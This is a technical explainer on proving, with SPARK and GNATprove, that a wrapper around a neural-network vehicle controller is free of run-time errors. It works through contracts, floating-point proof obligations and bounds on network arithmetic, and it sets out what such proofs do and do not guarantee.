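# Wrapping a learned controller in SPARK code proved free of run-time errors: what can and cannot be verified

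## SPARK, learned controllers, and the three claims a wrapper can make

SPARK is a programming language for software whose faults can kill people, such as flight control, railway signalling and air traffic control. It is a subset of Ada and comes with a tool, GNATprove, that can prove facts about a program before it runs. Most often, GNATprove is used to prove the modest claim that a program never raises a run-time error. A run-time error occurs when one of the language's own checks fails during execution, such as a check for overflow, division by zero or an array index out of range.

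Engineers increasingly use neural networks to steer vehicles and robots, but nobody can prove much about a large neural network. They can, however, put a small conventional program, called a wrapper, between the network and the machine, write it in SPARK, and prove things about the wrapper. A report that "the wrapper is proved" can mean any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

### Ada's checks, and what SPARK leaves out

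Ada won a contest that the US Department of Defense opened in the late 1970s to replace the many languages in its mission-critical embedded software, and its first standard appeared in 1983, as Marché and Kanig recount in an article on Ada and proof. Researchers at the University of Southampton did the preliminary work on SPARK in the mid-1980s, and the British company Praxis developed the language. Altran UK and AdaCore, a company that makes Ada compilers and tools, later continued the development jointly. The name comes from "SPADE Ada Kernel", which is still in the title of AdaCore's *SPARK LRM* (2011), the manual for the older version of SPARK. In that version, programmers wrote specifications as specially marked comments. When the 2012 revision of Ada made specifications part of the language itself, the developers rebuilt SPARK and its tools around them and released the result as SPARK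 2014. They added support for pointers in 2019.

Many features of Ada carry mandatory checks. Dross (2022), in *The Work of Proof in SPARK*, describes them as safety nets and says that the compiler can settle some in advance, but many happen only while the program runs, when a failed check raises an exception. AdaCore's beginner course, *Enhancing Verification with SPARK and Ada*, gives the example of a function that reads the element at position X + 10Y in an array of 100 numbers. A caller passes 1 and 10, which makes 101. The check fails before the program touches memory beyond the array, and the exception interrupts the function. Control then passes back up the chain of callers until one handles the exception. If none does, the program ends.

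High-integrity projects often do without this search for a handler, because the code behind it is complex and expensive to certify. Some send every exception to a single last procedure that must never return. The default version in GNAT, AdaCore's Ada compiler, loops forever. Others switch the checks off, and then the language no longer defines what a faulty program does. Both are bad on a moving vehicle, because the control program either stops controlling or carries on with a value that could be anything. A proof that no check can fail avoids both problems and justifies switching the checks off to save computing time.

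Such a proof needs a language that a tool can analyse completely, and full Ada is not one. AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* explains what SPARK forbids or restricts. With one narrow exception, evaluating an expression may not change the program's state, because the result could then depend on which part of the expression the compiler evaluated first. SPARK forbids aliasing, where two names refer to the same piece of memory, because an update through one name would silently change the value behind the other. It allows pointers, but assigning a pointer to a second variable transfers ownership of the memory, and the program may no longer read or write through the first. It forbids backward jumps because they create loops that are hard to identify, and loops need special treatment in a proof. It also forbids types for which the compiler inserts hidden calls, since a message about such a call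 would have no line of source code to refer to. These rules apply only to the parts of a project that programmers mark as SPARK. The rest stays ordinary Ada, and the proof does not cover it.

### Contracts and the five levels

A contract is a pair of conditions on a subprogram (Ada's term for a procedure or function). The precondition must hold at each call, and the postcondition must hold when the subprogram returns. AdaCore illustrates this with a procedure that adds one to an integer. The precondition is that the integer is below the largest value its type can hold, and the postcondition is that the new value equals the old value plus one. Without the precondition, GNATprove reports a possible overflow. With it, the procedure itself cannot overflow, and GNATprove instead checks every call for whether the integer could already be at its maximum.

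A contract can supply the facts that rule out a run-time error, or it can express what the code is for. The upper levels of SPARK use in AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a chapter of the tool's user guide, differ largely in how much of the code's purpose a team expresses in contracts.

| Level | What the analysis establishes | Where AdaCore advises it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code obeys SPARK's rules | An intermediate step during adoption |
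| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised data, no unintended use of global variables | As much of the code as possible |
| Silver | Absence of run-time errors | The default target for critical software |
| Gold | Key integrity properties, written as contracts | Selected parts with specific safety or security properties |
| Platinum | Contracts that cover the functional requirements in full | Only the parts with the highest integrity demands; rare in practice |

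Each level includes everything in the rows above it. Silver is popular because it gives a lot for the effort. It needs few contracts, and AdaCore says GNATprove typically proves 95 to 98 per cent of run-time checks automatically, which leaves engineers to prove the rest by hand or justify them in review. It also works at scale. iFACTS, a set of tools for British air traffic controllers that entered service in 2011, consists of more than 200,000 lines of SPARK at this level. Even at Platinum, the analysis does not cover the exception Ada raises when a program runs out of memory.

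### Learned controllers, and why engineers wrap them

A controller is the part of a machine that reads its sensors and decides, many times a second, what its motors and brakes should do. Traditionally an engineer writes the rule for these decisions. In a learned controller the rule is usually a neural network, a large formula whose parameters come from training on data, and nobody has verified its behaviour. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) gives two reasons why such networks are appealing: a large enough network can approximate any continuous control law with arbitrary accuracy, and it needs little enough computation to run at high frequency on embedded hardware. The paper also notes that deciding whether a system controlled by a neural network reliably settles to its target is NP-hard in general,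 even if the network has only one neuron. This means that no known method is efficient on every case.

A worst-case result like that does not rule out a proof for a particular network, and an active field of research looks for such proofs. The field's annual competition sets tasks that resemble contracts, each consisting of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical task takes one image of a handwritten digit and asks whether any image within a small distance of it would get a different label. The tool must either prove that no such image exists or produce one within the time limit. The organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still describe neural network verification as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

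Controllers are harder to verify than image classifiers because each output moves the machine and so changes the next input. A proof therefore has to follow the network and the machine together over many steps, rather than cover a single evaluation of the network. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) improves considerably on earlier methods but still calls scalability the central obstacle. Some solvers cannot handle large networks, others lose too much precision when they do, and the best cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that engineers can express only a limited range of properties for a network. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, safety-critical use requires guarantees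 that testing alone cannot give, so road tests and simulations are not enough.

One response is to restrict what the network can do instead of trying to verify it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They let the learned controller act only while the conditions that make this safe still hold.

A wrapper is the code that imposes such a restriction. It takes the controller's output as a mere request and decides what command, if any, goes to the actuators. The literature also calls this code, or the arrangement around it, a monitor, a shield, a safety filter or run-time assurance. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes some of these terms by the fate of a bad request: a shield rejects or replaces it, a safety filter alters it as little as possible, and run-time assurance switches to a trusted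 backup. That backup is the baseline controller, a simple and trusted rule that takes over when the wrapper rejects a request. (Some papers use "baseline controller" for the untrusted component instead, which can make them confusing to read side by side.)

The idea of a wrapper is older than its use on neural networks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft went into a dive. An automatic collision-avoidance system detected that it was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings, pulled up, and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The unverified controller was the pilot, and the system did not depend on what kind of controller it was. This independence is the main attraction of a wrapper, because its verification does not get harder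 as the network grows and does not have to be repeated when someone retrains the network.

However, a wrapper adds cost, complexity and more components that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They also do not regard a wrapper as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

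### One vehicle, three claims

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) along a straight road with an obstacle ahead. Every 0.1 seconds, or about every metre, a neural network computes a requested acceleration from the sensor readings. The wrapper receives this request and sends a command to the motor and brakes. Commands must lie between −4 m/s² (firm braking) and +2 m/s². The baseline controller can simply brake at −4 m/s² until the vehicle stops.

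Claim 1 is that the wrapper never raises a run-time error. This is the Silver level, and the evidence for it is a GNATprove analysis that leaves no run-time check in the wrapper unproved, together with support for the tool's assumptions. GNATprove turns each check into a logical formula and passes it to automatic provers. The claim covers whether the code finishes without a failed check, not which values it outputs. A wrapper that copied every request straight to the actuators would pass easily, since copying a legal number involves no arithmetic that could overflow. If the network output +50 m/s², the wrapper would send +50 m/s² to the motor.

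This gap turns up in real code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI coding agents wrote in SPARK, with 49,280 formulas proved. One component, an implementation of SSH, the standard protocol for secure remote login, was proved free of run-time errors even though the agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The opening handshake apparently succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against an independent implementation. The proofs missed the error because nobody had specified the correct field order as a property to prove.

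Claim 2 is that every command stays within the stated limits. Somebody now has to write the limits down, and a postcondition is the natural place:

```ada
function Limit_Command (Request : Float) return Float
  with Post => Limit_Command'Result in -4.0 .. 2.0;
```

GNATprove must then show that the result lies in this range for every legal request. The function body only needs to return max(−4, min(2, request)). This is a Gold-level claim in AdaCore's terms. It also depends on Claim 1, because a postcondition applies only when a subprogram returns normally, and a function that ends with an exception returns no command.

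Part of the evidence for Claim 2 has to come from people. They must confirm that the function's result is what goes to the actuators and that −4 and 2 are the right limits, because GNATprove would also prove a postcondition with −40 and 20. Someone also has to read the contracts, because a clean GNATprove run doesn't show that they limit anything. GNATprove runs identically at Silver and Gold, since `--mode=silver` and `--mode=gold` are both synonyms of `--mode=all`. According to AdaCore, the levels differ in the objectives of the verification. Two wrappers can therefore have equally clean results when only one has a contract that limits anything.

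Claim 3 is that the vehicle never hits the obstacle. Limiting the command does not guarantee this. If the obstacle is 30 m ahead and the network requests +2 m/s² every time, the vehicle hits it after about 2.4 seconds, at nearly 15 m/s, even though every command is within the limits. Even the best command within the limits can come too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It satisfies the requirement because it has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the requirement now from the smaller set of states from which the controller can keep satisfying it forever, and count only the smaller set as safe.

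The evidence for Claim 3 therefore starts with a model of how the vehicle moves. The proof also needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every 0.1-second step preserves. Here the invariant is roughly that the vehicle always has enough room left to stop, and the proof must show that the wrapper's rule preserves it for any request the network might make. Some of this mathematics can go into SPARK contracts. The rest of the evidence has to be measured: how strongly the brakes slow the vehicle on a wet road, how far off the distance sensor can be, and how long a command takes to act. These measurements matter because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, guarantees derived from the model no longer hold where the real system departs significantly from it.

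## Proving that the wrapper cannot raise a run-time error

To judge a request, the wrapper must compare the distance to the obstacle with the vehicle's stopping distance. At speed V and constant braking B, the stopping distance is V²/(2B), or 12.5 m at 10 m/s and 4 m/s². In Ada the formula is `V * V / (2.0 * B)`, and this expression is enough to show how GNATprove gets from source code to proof.

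The tool first rejects code that breaks SPARK's rules, then traces how data moves between variables. Next it translates each subprogram into WhyML, the language of a verification tool called Why3, and Why3 generates the proof obligations. Automatic solvers then try to prove them.

### What the language rules buy

Suppose GNATprove has established that the gap to the obstacle is 30 m, and the next statement sets the command to −4. In SPARK the gap is still 30 m afterwards, because the rule against aliasing guarantees that the two names refer to different memory. Without that rule, GNATprove would have to show at every assignment that the other variables kept their values, or discard what it had established about them. AdaCore describes verification with aliasing as less precise and more laborious. Ownership extends the guarantee to pointers by letting either one pointer read and write a piece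 of memory, or several only read it, at any moment. GNATprove can therefore treat the memory a pointer refers to much like an ordinary variable.

The ban on side effects in expressions lets GNATprove treat an Ada function as a mathematical function, and contracts depend on this. A postcondition that mentions `Stopping_Distance (V, B)` could not reliably describe the program's state if evaluating it changed `V`.

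SPARK also requires ordinary functions to terminate whenever their precondition holds, because a function that never returns can satisfy a contradictory contract. For example, if a function's postcondition requires its result to be both above and below zero, but its body loops forever, no execution violates the contract. But GNATprove turns function contracts into axioms for the solvers, and a solver can prove anything from a contradictory axiom, including that a failing check succeeds. GNATprove looks for such cases, though AdaCore warns that a contract no function could satisfy may still make the analysis unsound.

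Before any proof, flow analysis tracks which variables each path through the code reads and writes, ignoring their values. It catches, for example, an `if` statement that sets the command in one branch and leaves it unset in the other. Unlike Ada, SPARK requires a subprogram to completely initialise each of its outputs before it returns, and a caller to completely initialise each input before the call.

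The proof stage relies on this result. If the program declares V with a range of 0 to 60, the solvers assume its value is in that range, but an uninitialised V could contain any bit pattern. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity*, a chapter of its SPARK course, therefore says the later steps are sound only once no unjustified flow messages remain. A developer can suppress such a message with a written justification, but is then responsible for making sure the variable is initialised.

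### One expression, five obligations

The simplest version of the function accepts any single-precision number:

```ada
function Stopping_Distance (V, B : Float) return Float is
  (V * V / (2.0 * B));
```

The largest finite number in this format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the multiplication overflows once V exceeds about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. No vehicle travels that fast, but the code does not limit V, and a corrupted sensor reading could be that large. B can also be zero. Requiring B to be positive would not be enough, because a tiny B makes the quotient overflow even at an ordinary speed.

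The developer can put the missing physical knowledge into the types:

```ada
subtype Speed    is Float range 0.0 .. 60.0;    --  m/s
subtype Braking  is Float range 3.0 .. 8.0;     --  m/s2
subtype Distance is Float range 0.0 .. 600.0;   --  m

function Stopping_Distance (V : Speed; B : Braking) return Distance is
  (V * V / (2.0 * B));
```

The formula is the same, but now every obligation holds:

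| Obligation | V and B can be any `Float` | V in 0 to 60, B in 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| `V * V` does not overflow | Fails for V above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Holds: at most 3,600 |
| `2.0 * B` does not overflow | Fails for B above about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Holds: at most 16 |
| `2.0 * B` is not zero | Fails for B = 0 | Holds: at least 6 |
| The quotient does not overflow | Fails for V = 60, B = 10⁻³⁶ | Holds: at most 600 |
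| The result is within its declared range | No such obligation | Holds: 0 to 600 |

For the solvers, each row becomes a formula. The first one looks roughly like this:

```text
0 ≤ V ≤ 60  and  3 ≤ B ≤ 8   implies   is_finite (mul (RNE, V, V))
```

Here `mul` is floating-point multiplication, and `RNE` is rounding to the nearest representable number, with ties going to the even one. *Automating the Verification of Floating-Point Programs* (Fumex, Marché and Moy, 2017) describes the translation that produces such formulas. For the statement `X := X + 2.0`, the WhyML version assumes that X is finite and performs the addition with a stated rounding mode. It then asserts that the result is finite, which creates the proof obligation, and assigns the result to X.

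The rounding mode has to be explicit because Ada does not specify one for arithmetic, and the proof requires each operation to have exactly one result. SPARK uses `RNE`, and AdaCore's *Semantics of Floating Point Operations* tells developers to force the hardware into this mode where necessary. When a constant such as 0.1 has no exact binary representation, the compiler rounds it and GNATprove then passes the rounded value to Why3, so the proof and the executable use the same number.

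These floating-point obligations are stricter than the checks in the running program. According to GNAT's *Floating Point Operations*, compiled code on most processors returns infinity for 1.0/0.0 and NaN for 0.0/0.0, without raising an exception. GNATprove counts both as errors. Suppose a wrapper brakes only when `Stopping_Distance (V, B) > Gap` is true. If the distance is NaN, the test is false and the wrapper does not brake. Developers can make the running program detect overflow too by declaring a subtype with an explicit range, as GCC's *Pragma Check_Float_Overflow* explains.

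### From the formula to a verdict

Most checks depend on earlier statements, so Why3 works backwards from the check to the start of the subprogram. Suppose the wrapper stores the stopping distance in D and then computes `Margin := Gap - D`. The check requires that Gap − D is finite. The previous statement set D to V²/(2B), so Why3 substitutes that expression for D. It continues until the condition contains only the subprogram's inputs. The known facts about those inputs come from their types and the subprogram's precondition. If the code branches, the check may produce one formula for each path. In "progressive" mode, one of three available, GNATprove tries the whole check first and splits it by path only if that fails.

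The solvers are mostly SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects. To prove a check, the solver receives the known facts and the negation of the condition being checked. If it shows that no values satisfy both, the check cannot fail. If it finds values that do, GNATprove may report them as a counterexample, such as B = 0 for the unconstrained function. The solver may also run out of time or stop without an answer.

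Such solvers have difficulty with floating-point numbers, and Fumex and colleagues gave GNATprove two ways of presenting them. For Z3, a Microsoft solver with built-in floating-point support, GNATprove used the numbers' actual format of sign, exponent and mantissa. For solvers without such support, it supplied axioms about real numbers and rounding. Under one axiom, rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Under another, rounding a number x to single precision changes it by at most 2⁻²⁴|x| plus a tiny constant.

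The team proved in Coq, an interactive proof assistant, that their axioms agree with the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. This improved on the previous version of GNATprove, which mapped both +0 and −0 to the real number zero and was therefore unsound for programs that distinguish the two. Its rounding axioms had been checked only by human review.

### One subprogram at a time

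GNATprove analyses each subprogram separately. When one subprogram calls another, GNATprove normally uses the called subprogram's contract and ignores its body. In AdaCore's example, a program sets X to two below the maximum integer, calls the procedure that adds one to an integer, and then adds one more itself. The result is the maximum, so nothing overflows. But if the procedure has no postcondition, GNATprove must allow for any value of X after the call, and it reports a possible overflow. Adding the postcondition that the new X equals the old X plus one removes the message.

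GNATprove makes two exceptions. It can analyse a small local subprogram that has no contract as if its body were written at the point of the call. For a function that consists of a single expression, such as `Stopping_Distance`, it uses the expression as the postcondition.

Parameter types work like preconditions. Because `Stopping_Distance` accepts only a `Speed`, every call requires a proof that the value passed lies between 0 and 60. This moves part of the work to the code that reads the sensors, which must handle out-of-range readings such as 10³⁰. In return, the difficulty of each proof depends on one subprogram and the contracts it uses, not on the size of the whole program.

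Loops need a similar summary, because the tool cannot examine an unlimited number of iterations one by one. The developer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that must hold each time execution reaches a given point in the loop. Suppose the wrapper counts how many of the last 600 requests, one minute's worth, it rejected, and `Count` has the range 0 to 600:

```ada
Count := 0;
for I in 1 .. 600 loop
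   if Was_Rejected (I) then
      Count := Count + 1;
   end if;
   pragma Loop_Invariant (Count <= I);
end loop;
```

Without the invariant, GNATprove can assume only that `Count` is within its range at the start of an arbitrary iteration. `Count` might already be 600, in which case adding one would take it out of range. The invariant allows a proof by induction. `Count` is at most 1 after the first iteration, and if it was at most I − 1 after the previous iteration, it is at most I after this one, so it never exceeds 600.

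### Correct code that stays unproved

An unproved obligation often means that the code is wrong, and developers should consider that first. Even a formula that is correct over the real numbers can fail in floating point. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, used SPARK for a program that manages an error budget while an automated system tests scientific hypotheses. The program's rule never spends more than the remaining budget over the real numbers, but Sargsyan found a two-step example that overspends by 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷ in double precision. The proof succeeded only after Sargsyan added a condition that leaves a small margin.

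When GNATprove cannot prove correct code, the most common cause is missing information. AdaCore's course has a procedure that increases a number up to a cap C, where C is a variable with the initial value 100. The procedure behaves correctly for that cap, but GNATprove cannot prove its postcondition. The counterexample has C = 0, which is possible because other code could change C. Declaring C as a constant solves the problem. For numerical code, narrower types often supply the missing information, as they did for `Stopping_Distance`.

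Other obligations are true and fully specified, but too hard for the solvers to prove. No algorithm can decide every formula in the logic that GNATprove uses, and multiplication, division and floating point cause particular trouble. Fumex and colleagues give a simple-looking example in which X lies between 10 and 1,000, so X + 2.0 is at least 12. The older GNATprove could not prove this because its rounding axioms overestimated the possible error and allowed a result slightly below 12. The upper limit of 600 m in `Distance` could cause the same problem, since the largest possible result is exactly 600 m. If a solver failed there, raising the limit to 601 m would add some margin for rounding and make no practical difference.

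AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* suggests adding assertions at intermediate points to find where the proof fails. GNATprove must prove each assertion, but can then use it in later proofs. Developers can also raise the proof level, a setting from 0 to 4, to run more solvers and give them more time.

Sometimes rewriting the expression works better than other ways of helping the prover. Each step of Sargsyan's program spends a fraction γ of the budget W, and the obvious code computes what remains as W − γW. The result is never negative, even after rounding, but the proof depends on rounding preserving order, and GNATprove could not complete it at level 2 or 4. Written as (1 − γ)W, the same quantity is a product of two non-negative numbers, and GNATprove automatically proved that it is never negative.

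If a solver lacks a general fact, the developer can supply it as a lemma. AdaCore's *Information Hiding and Context Management in SPARK* (2026) explains that a lemma in SPARK is a procedure that has a contract but does nothing when the program runs. GNATprove proves once that the postcondition follows from the precondition. At each call, it must prove the precondition and can then use the postcondition as a fact. For the hardest obligations, a person, or lately an AI agent, can construct the proof step by step in an interactive prover.

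Developers can also tell GNATprove to assume a fact, or mark a check as reviewed. Both remove the message without proving anything, so the claim that the wrapper cannot raise a run-time error rests partly on human judgement.

### Too many facts

Dross, Huguet and Kanig (2026) report in *Managing the Proof Context in SPARK* that solvers slow down as the context of an obligation grows. The context is everything in the obligation apart from the goal, so giving a solver more facts can make a proof harder. A larger context also makes solvers unstable, so that a small, logically irrelevant change can greatly alter the effort a proof takes. An edit elsewhere in the code could therefore cause a previously successful proof of the wrapper to fail.

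The obvious remedy is to delete facts about functions that the obligation never mentions. The developers of SPARK label each axiom with the symbol it helps to define, so that the tool can drop the symbol and its axioms together. Without the labels, a search finds the cosine mentioned in its own axioms, treats the function as in use, and keeps them all. On the developers' benchmarks, deletion without labels kept 42 per cent of the declarations and 73 per cent of the axioms, while deletion with labels kept 17 per cent of each. With the labels, the solvers proved more of the easy obligations quickly, but the hard ones benefited little, perhaps because they needed more of the context.

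Developers can also hide facts. By default, GNATprove hides the body of a package (a named group of declarations and subprograms) when it analyses code elsewhere. In a test with 4,494 obligations, hiding package bodies enabled Z3 to prove 57 more but made little difference to another solver, cvc5. A developer can end a block of code with a single assertion that replaces everything the analysis had gathered from that block. Finding the right facts to hide can take a lot of trial and error.

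### How much the solvers do by themselves

Fumex and colleagues tested their method on 22 small floating-point examples, 20 of which came from industrial needs. Eleven were reduced versions of real code, and the other eleven were rules that engineers had added to the prover by hand as axioms. The 2014 release of SPARK could prove none of the 22. The new method proved them all using a combination of six tools, two of which were prototypes. Six of the examples were each proved by only one tool, so the choice of solvers matters a lot for code like the wrapper's. Colibri, one of the prototypes, has since joined the regular set, and Philipp used it in 2026 alongside Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3.

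The same paper has a case study that is closer to a controller. The program computes the speed of a device under gravity and air resistance. Two of the tools each proved without help that nothing overflows. It was much harder to prove that the speed stays within a bound that grows with each time step. That proof took twelve intermediate assertions, and different tools proved different ones.

The best large-scale figures come from iFACTS, the British air traffic control system. Chapman, in *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS*, a conference talk from 2014, reports 152,927 proof obligations for the absence of run-time errors:

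| How the team settled them | Obligations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 151,026 | 98.76% |
| Automatically, after engineers added lemmas | 1,701 | 1.11% |
| By human review | 200 | 0.13% |

Programmers had to settle every obligation before they could add code to the shared version. This was practical because the team could rerun the entire proof in under 15 minutes by running many proofs in parallel and reusing stored results. A nightly run repeated the proof without the stored results. The figures come from the older generation of SPARK and its prover, so they do not measure today's GNATprove, but they fit AdaCore's current estimate of 95 to 98 per cent.

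A high percentage of automatic proofs is a poor measure of labour, since the last one per cent can take most of the time. Asked on a mailing list how long the manual part had taken, Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*, replied that nobody had recorded the time separately, because developers did it as part of their normal work. He added that one good lemma could automate hundreds of proofs.

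AdaCore's *Using SPARK to Prove AoRTE in Robot Navigation Software* (2014) describes how Piotr Trojanek and Kerstin Eder of the University of Bristol translated three robot navigation programs, each of about 1,000 lines, from C into SPARK. They completed the proof for one program after inspecting a few obligations by hand. For the other two, the tool proved 94 and 90 per cent of the obligations. Their proofs treated floating-point numbers as real numbers, which today's GNATprove does not do. Even before the proof, when they ran the SPARK versions in simulation, Ada's checks exposed errors that the widely used C programs shared, including an attempt to read the array element at index −1.

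GNATprove settled all 778 checks in Sargsyan's floating-point program, 716 with solvers and 62 by flow analysis. The effort depended heavily on the property. A simple version of the budget, with a proof that it never becomes negative, took 30 solver checks, while proving that the published spending rule stays within the budget despite rounding took 532. Philipp's experience with AI agents suggests that this work is taking less human time. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write one encryption scheme and prove it free of run-time errors, while the agents needed about six hours of human supervision for a comparable result. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only.

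Claim 1 also needs much less specification than a full proof of what the code computes. iFACTS has 74,000 lines of contracts for 529,000 lines of code, about one for every seven. In *Assessing Formal Verification in SPARK*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Blanovschi (2025) proved full functional correctness for two sorting algorithms and a hash map, and needed six to ten lines of specification for every line of executable code.

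### What a clean result excludes

Once GNATprove has discharged every proof obligation, the wrapper cannot overflow, divide by zero, read or write outside an array, store a value outside its declared range or read an uninitialised variable. Its own arithmetic cannot produce infinity or NaN. These guarantees hold for every input that the types and preconditions allow, which testing could not establish for code of realistic size.

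The proof does not show that the formula is correct. Philipp's agents wrote an encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, that always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. GNATprove proved every run-time check, and the code passed the standard tests for the smallest version. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

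Narrow types catch some errors of this kind by luck. If the developer forgot the 2 and wrote `V * V / B`, the result could reach 1,200 m, and GNATprove would report that it might exceed the 600 m limit of `Distance`. But `V * V / (4.0 * B)` satisfies all five obligations and gives half the true stopping distance. At 10 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², the wrapper would compute 6.25 m instead of 12.5 m. A vehicle that began to brake 6.25 m from the obstacle would hit it at about 7 m/s.

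## Putting the neural network itself inside SPARK

GNATprove could in principle check the network as well as the wrapper. A trained neural network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions such as max(0, x). It needs no pointers, and its loops run a known number of times. An engineer could write the network in SPARK and prove it free of run-time errors, or leave it outside SPARK and treat its output as untrusted data. Writing it in SPARK makes sense only if the proof is feasible and rules out errors that matter.

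### From a weighted average to a neuron

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights fixed by training, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It applies a simple activation function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Nearly all the arithmetic is therefore in the weighted sums.

In *Making Proofs of Floating-Point Programs Accessible to Regular Developers*, Dross and Kanig proved that a computation much like the neuron's is free of overflow. Their program computes the weighted average of 100 single-precision numbers by dividing the sum of the weighted values by the sum of the weights. With unrestricted inputs, GNATprove reported a possible overflow at every arithmetic operation, so they gave the inputs narrower types. Each value lies within ±167,772 (2²⁴/100, rounded down), and each weight is either zero or between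 2⁻⁶³ and 1.

The limit on the values comes from single precision, which represents every integer up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly. Adding 167,772 a hundred times therefore gives exactly 167,772 × 100. This let Dross and Kanig use a simple bound, in which the sum of the first I weighted values is at most 167,772 × I in absolute value. The lower limit on the weights prevents the division from overflowing, which could happen if the sum of the weights were tiny but not zero. With this limit, the quotient cannot exceed about 1.5 × 10²⁶.

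Even with suitable bounds, the solvers could not complete the proof, so Dross and Kanig supplied two lemmas. The first is that if a ≤ b, then a + c ≤ b + c even after rounding. The second is that floating-point addition of small integers is exact. Together they support a proof by induction. If the first I − 1 terms add up to at most 167,772 × (I − 1), and the next term is at most 167,772, then the new sum is at most 167,772 × I. The complete example, which also includes a proof about rounding error, produced 619 proof obligations, and proving them took all three of SPARK's standard solvers.

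A neuron does the same arithmetic as the numerator of this fraction. Its weights can be negative or larger than 1, so the bounds are different, but the same argument applies. The 2⁻⁶³ limit is unnecessary because the neuron does not divide.

### The worst case grows with every layer

The output of a single neuron is easy to bound, but the bound can grow with each layer because one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Suppose every neuron has 100 inputs and weights between −2 and 2, and the network's own inputs lie between −1 and 1. In the first layer, each product is then at most 2 in size, and each sum is at most 200. The popular activation function ReLU, max(0, x), leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the second layer may receive inputs of 200 and produce 200 × 200 = 40,000. After n layers the worst case is 200ⁿ.

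Sixteen layers give a bound of about 6.6 × 10³⁶, below the single-precision maximum of 3.4 × 10³⁸. A seventeenth layer raises the bound to about 1.3 × 10³⁹, and the proof fails. Biases of up to 2 raise these bounds by only about 1 per cent. Rounding also has little effect, although the bounds exceed 2²⁴ from the fourth layer on, so the lemma about exact addition no longer applies. A developer could allow for rounding by using a factor of 201 per layer, and the bound for sixteen layers would still be below the maximum.

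Better solvers would not help with the seventeenth layer, because the types allow a network in which every weight is 2, and that network overflows. Training is unlikely to produce such weights, but GNATprove uses only the declared ranges.

Double precision postpones the problem to the 134th layer. Smaller weights also help, because the growth factor is the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights. If that sum never exceeds 5, single precision is enough for about 55 layers. But retraining changes the weights, so someone would have to establish the bound on the sum again each time.

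A more robust solution is to clamp the numbers between layers, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Every layer then starts from the same range, no sum exceeds 200, and one proof covers any number of layers:

```ada
subtype Signal is Float range -1.0 .. 1.0;
subtype Weight is Float range -2.0 .. 2.0;
type Signals is array (1 .. 100) of Signal;
type Weights is array (1 .. 100) of Weight;

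function Neuron (X : Signals; W : Weights) return Signal is
   Sum : Float := 0.0;
begin
   for I in 1 .. 100 loop
      Sum := Sum + W (I) * X (I);
      pragma Loop_Invariant (abs Sum <= 2.0 * Float (I));
   end loop;
   return Float'Max (-1.0, Float'Min (1.0, Sum));
end Neuron;
```

This sketch omits the bias and uses the clamp as the activation function. The loop invariant plays the same role as the bound of 167,772 × I, and GNATprove would probably need similar lemmas to prove it.

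Dross and Kanig point out that saturating operations, which stop at a limit instead of overflowing, change the algorithm if a number ever reaches the limit. Clamping has the same effect. An engineer can train the network with the clamp in place, so that the weights take it into account, or set the limit so high that the clamp almost never acts. Even a limit of one million keeps every sum below 200 million, which is far too small to overflow.

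Many networks already keep their numbers small by normalising them, typically by subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brings back division and adds a square root. SPARK's contract for the library's square root guarantees little more than that the result is positive for positive arguments and correct for 0 and 1. The contract is weak because Ada does not require such functions to follow the floating-point standard on every platform. A solver therefore cannot rule out a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴⁰, and dividing by that could overflow. The developer can supply a stronger fact as an axiom, after checking that it holds on the actual hardware, or can replace any divisor below 0.001 with 0.001. With that minimum, if the layer's outputs lie within ±200, they differ from their mean by at most 400, and the quotient is at most 400,000.

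Activation functions that use exponentials need similar care. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), always lies between 0 and 1, but e⁻ˣ exceeds the single-precision maximum when x is below about −88.7.

With these precautions, a proof could rule out overflow, NaN and out-of-range array indices for every permitted input and every set of weights within ±2. It would still hold after retraining as long as the new weights stayed in that range. But it would not show that the network drives well, because it would also hold for random weights in that range, or for a network whose weights are all zero, which requests the same acceleration in every situation.

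### Proving what the network outputs

Dedicated verifiers can prove facts about the outputs of a particular trained network. For example, an engineer might use one to check that the network always requests firm braking when the speed is close to 10 m/s and the gap is between 13 and 15 m.

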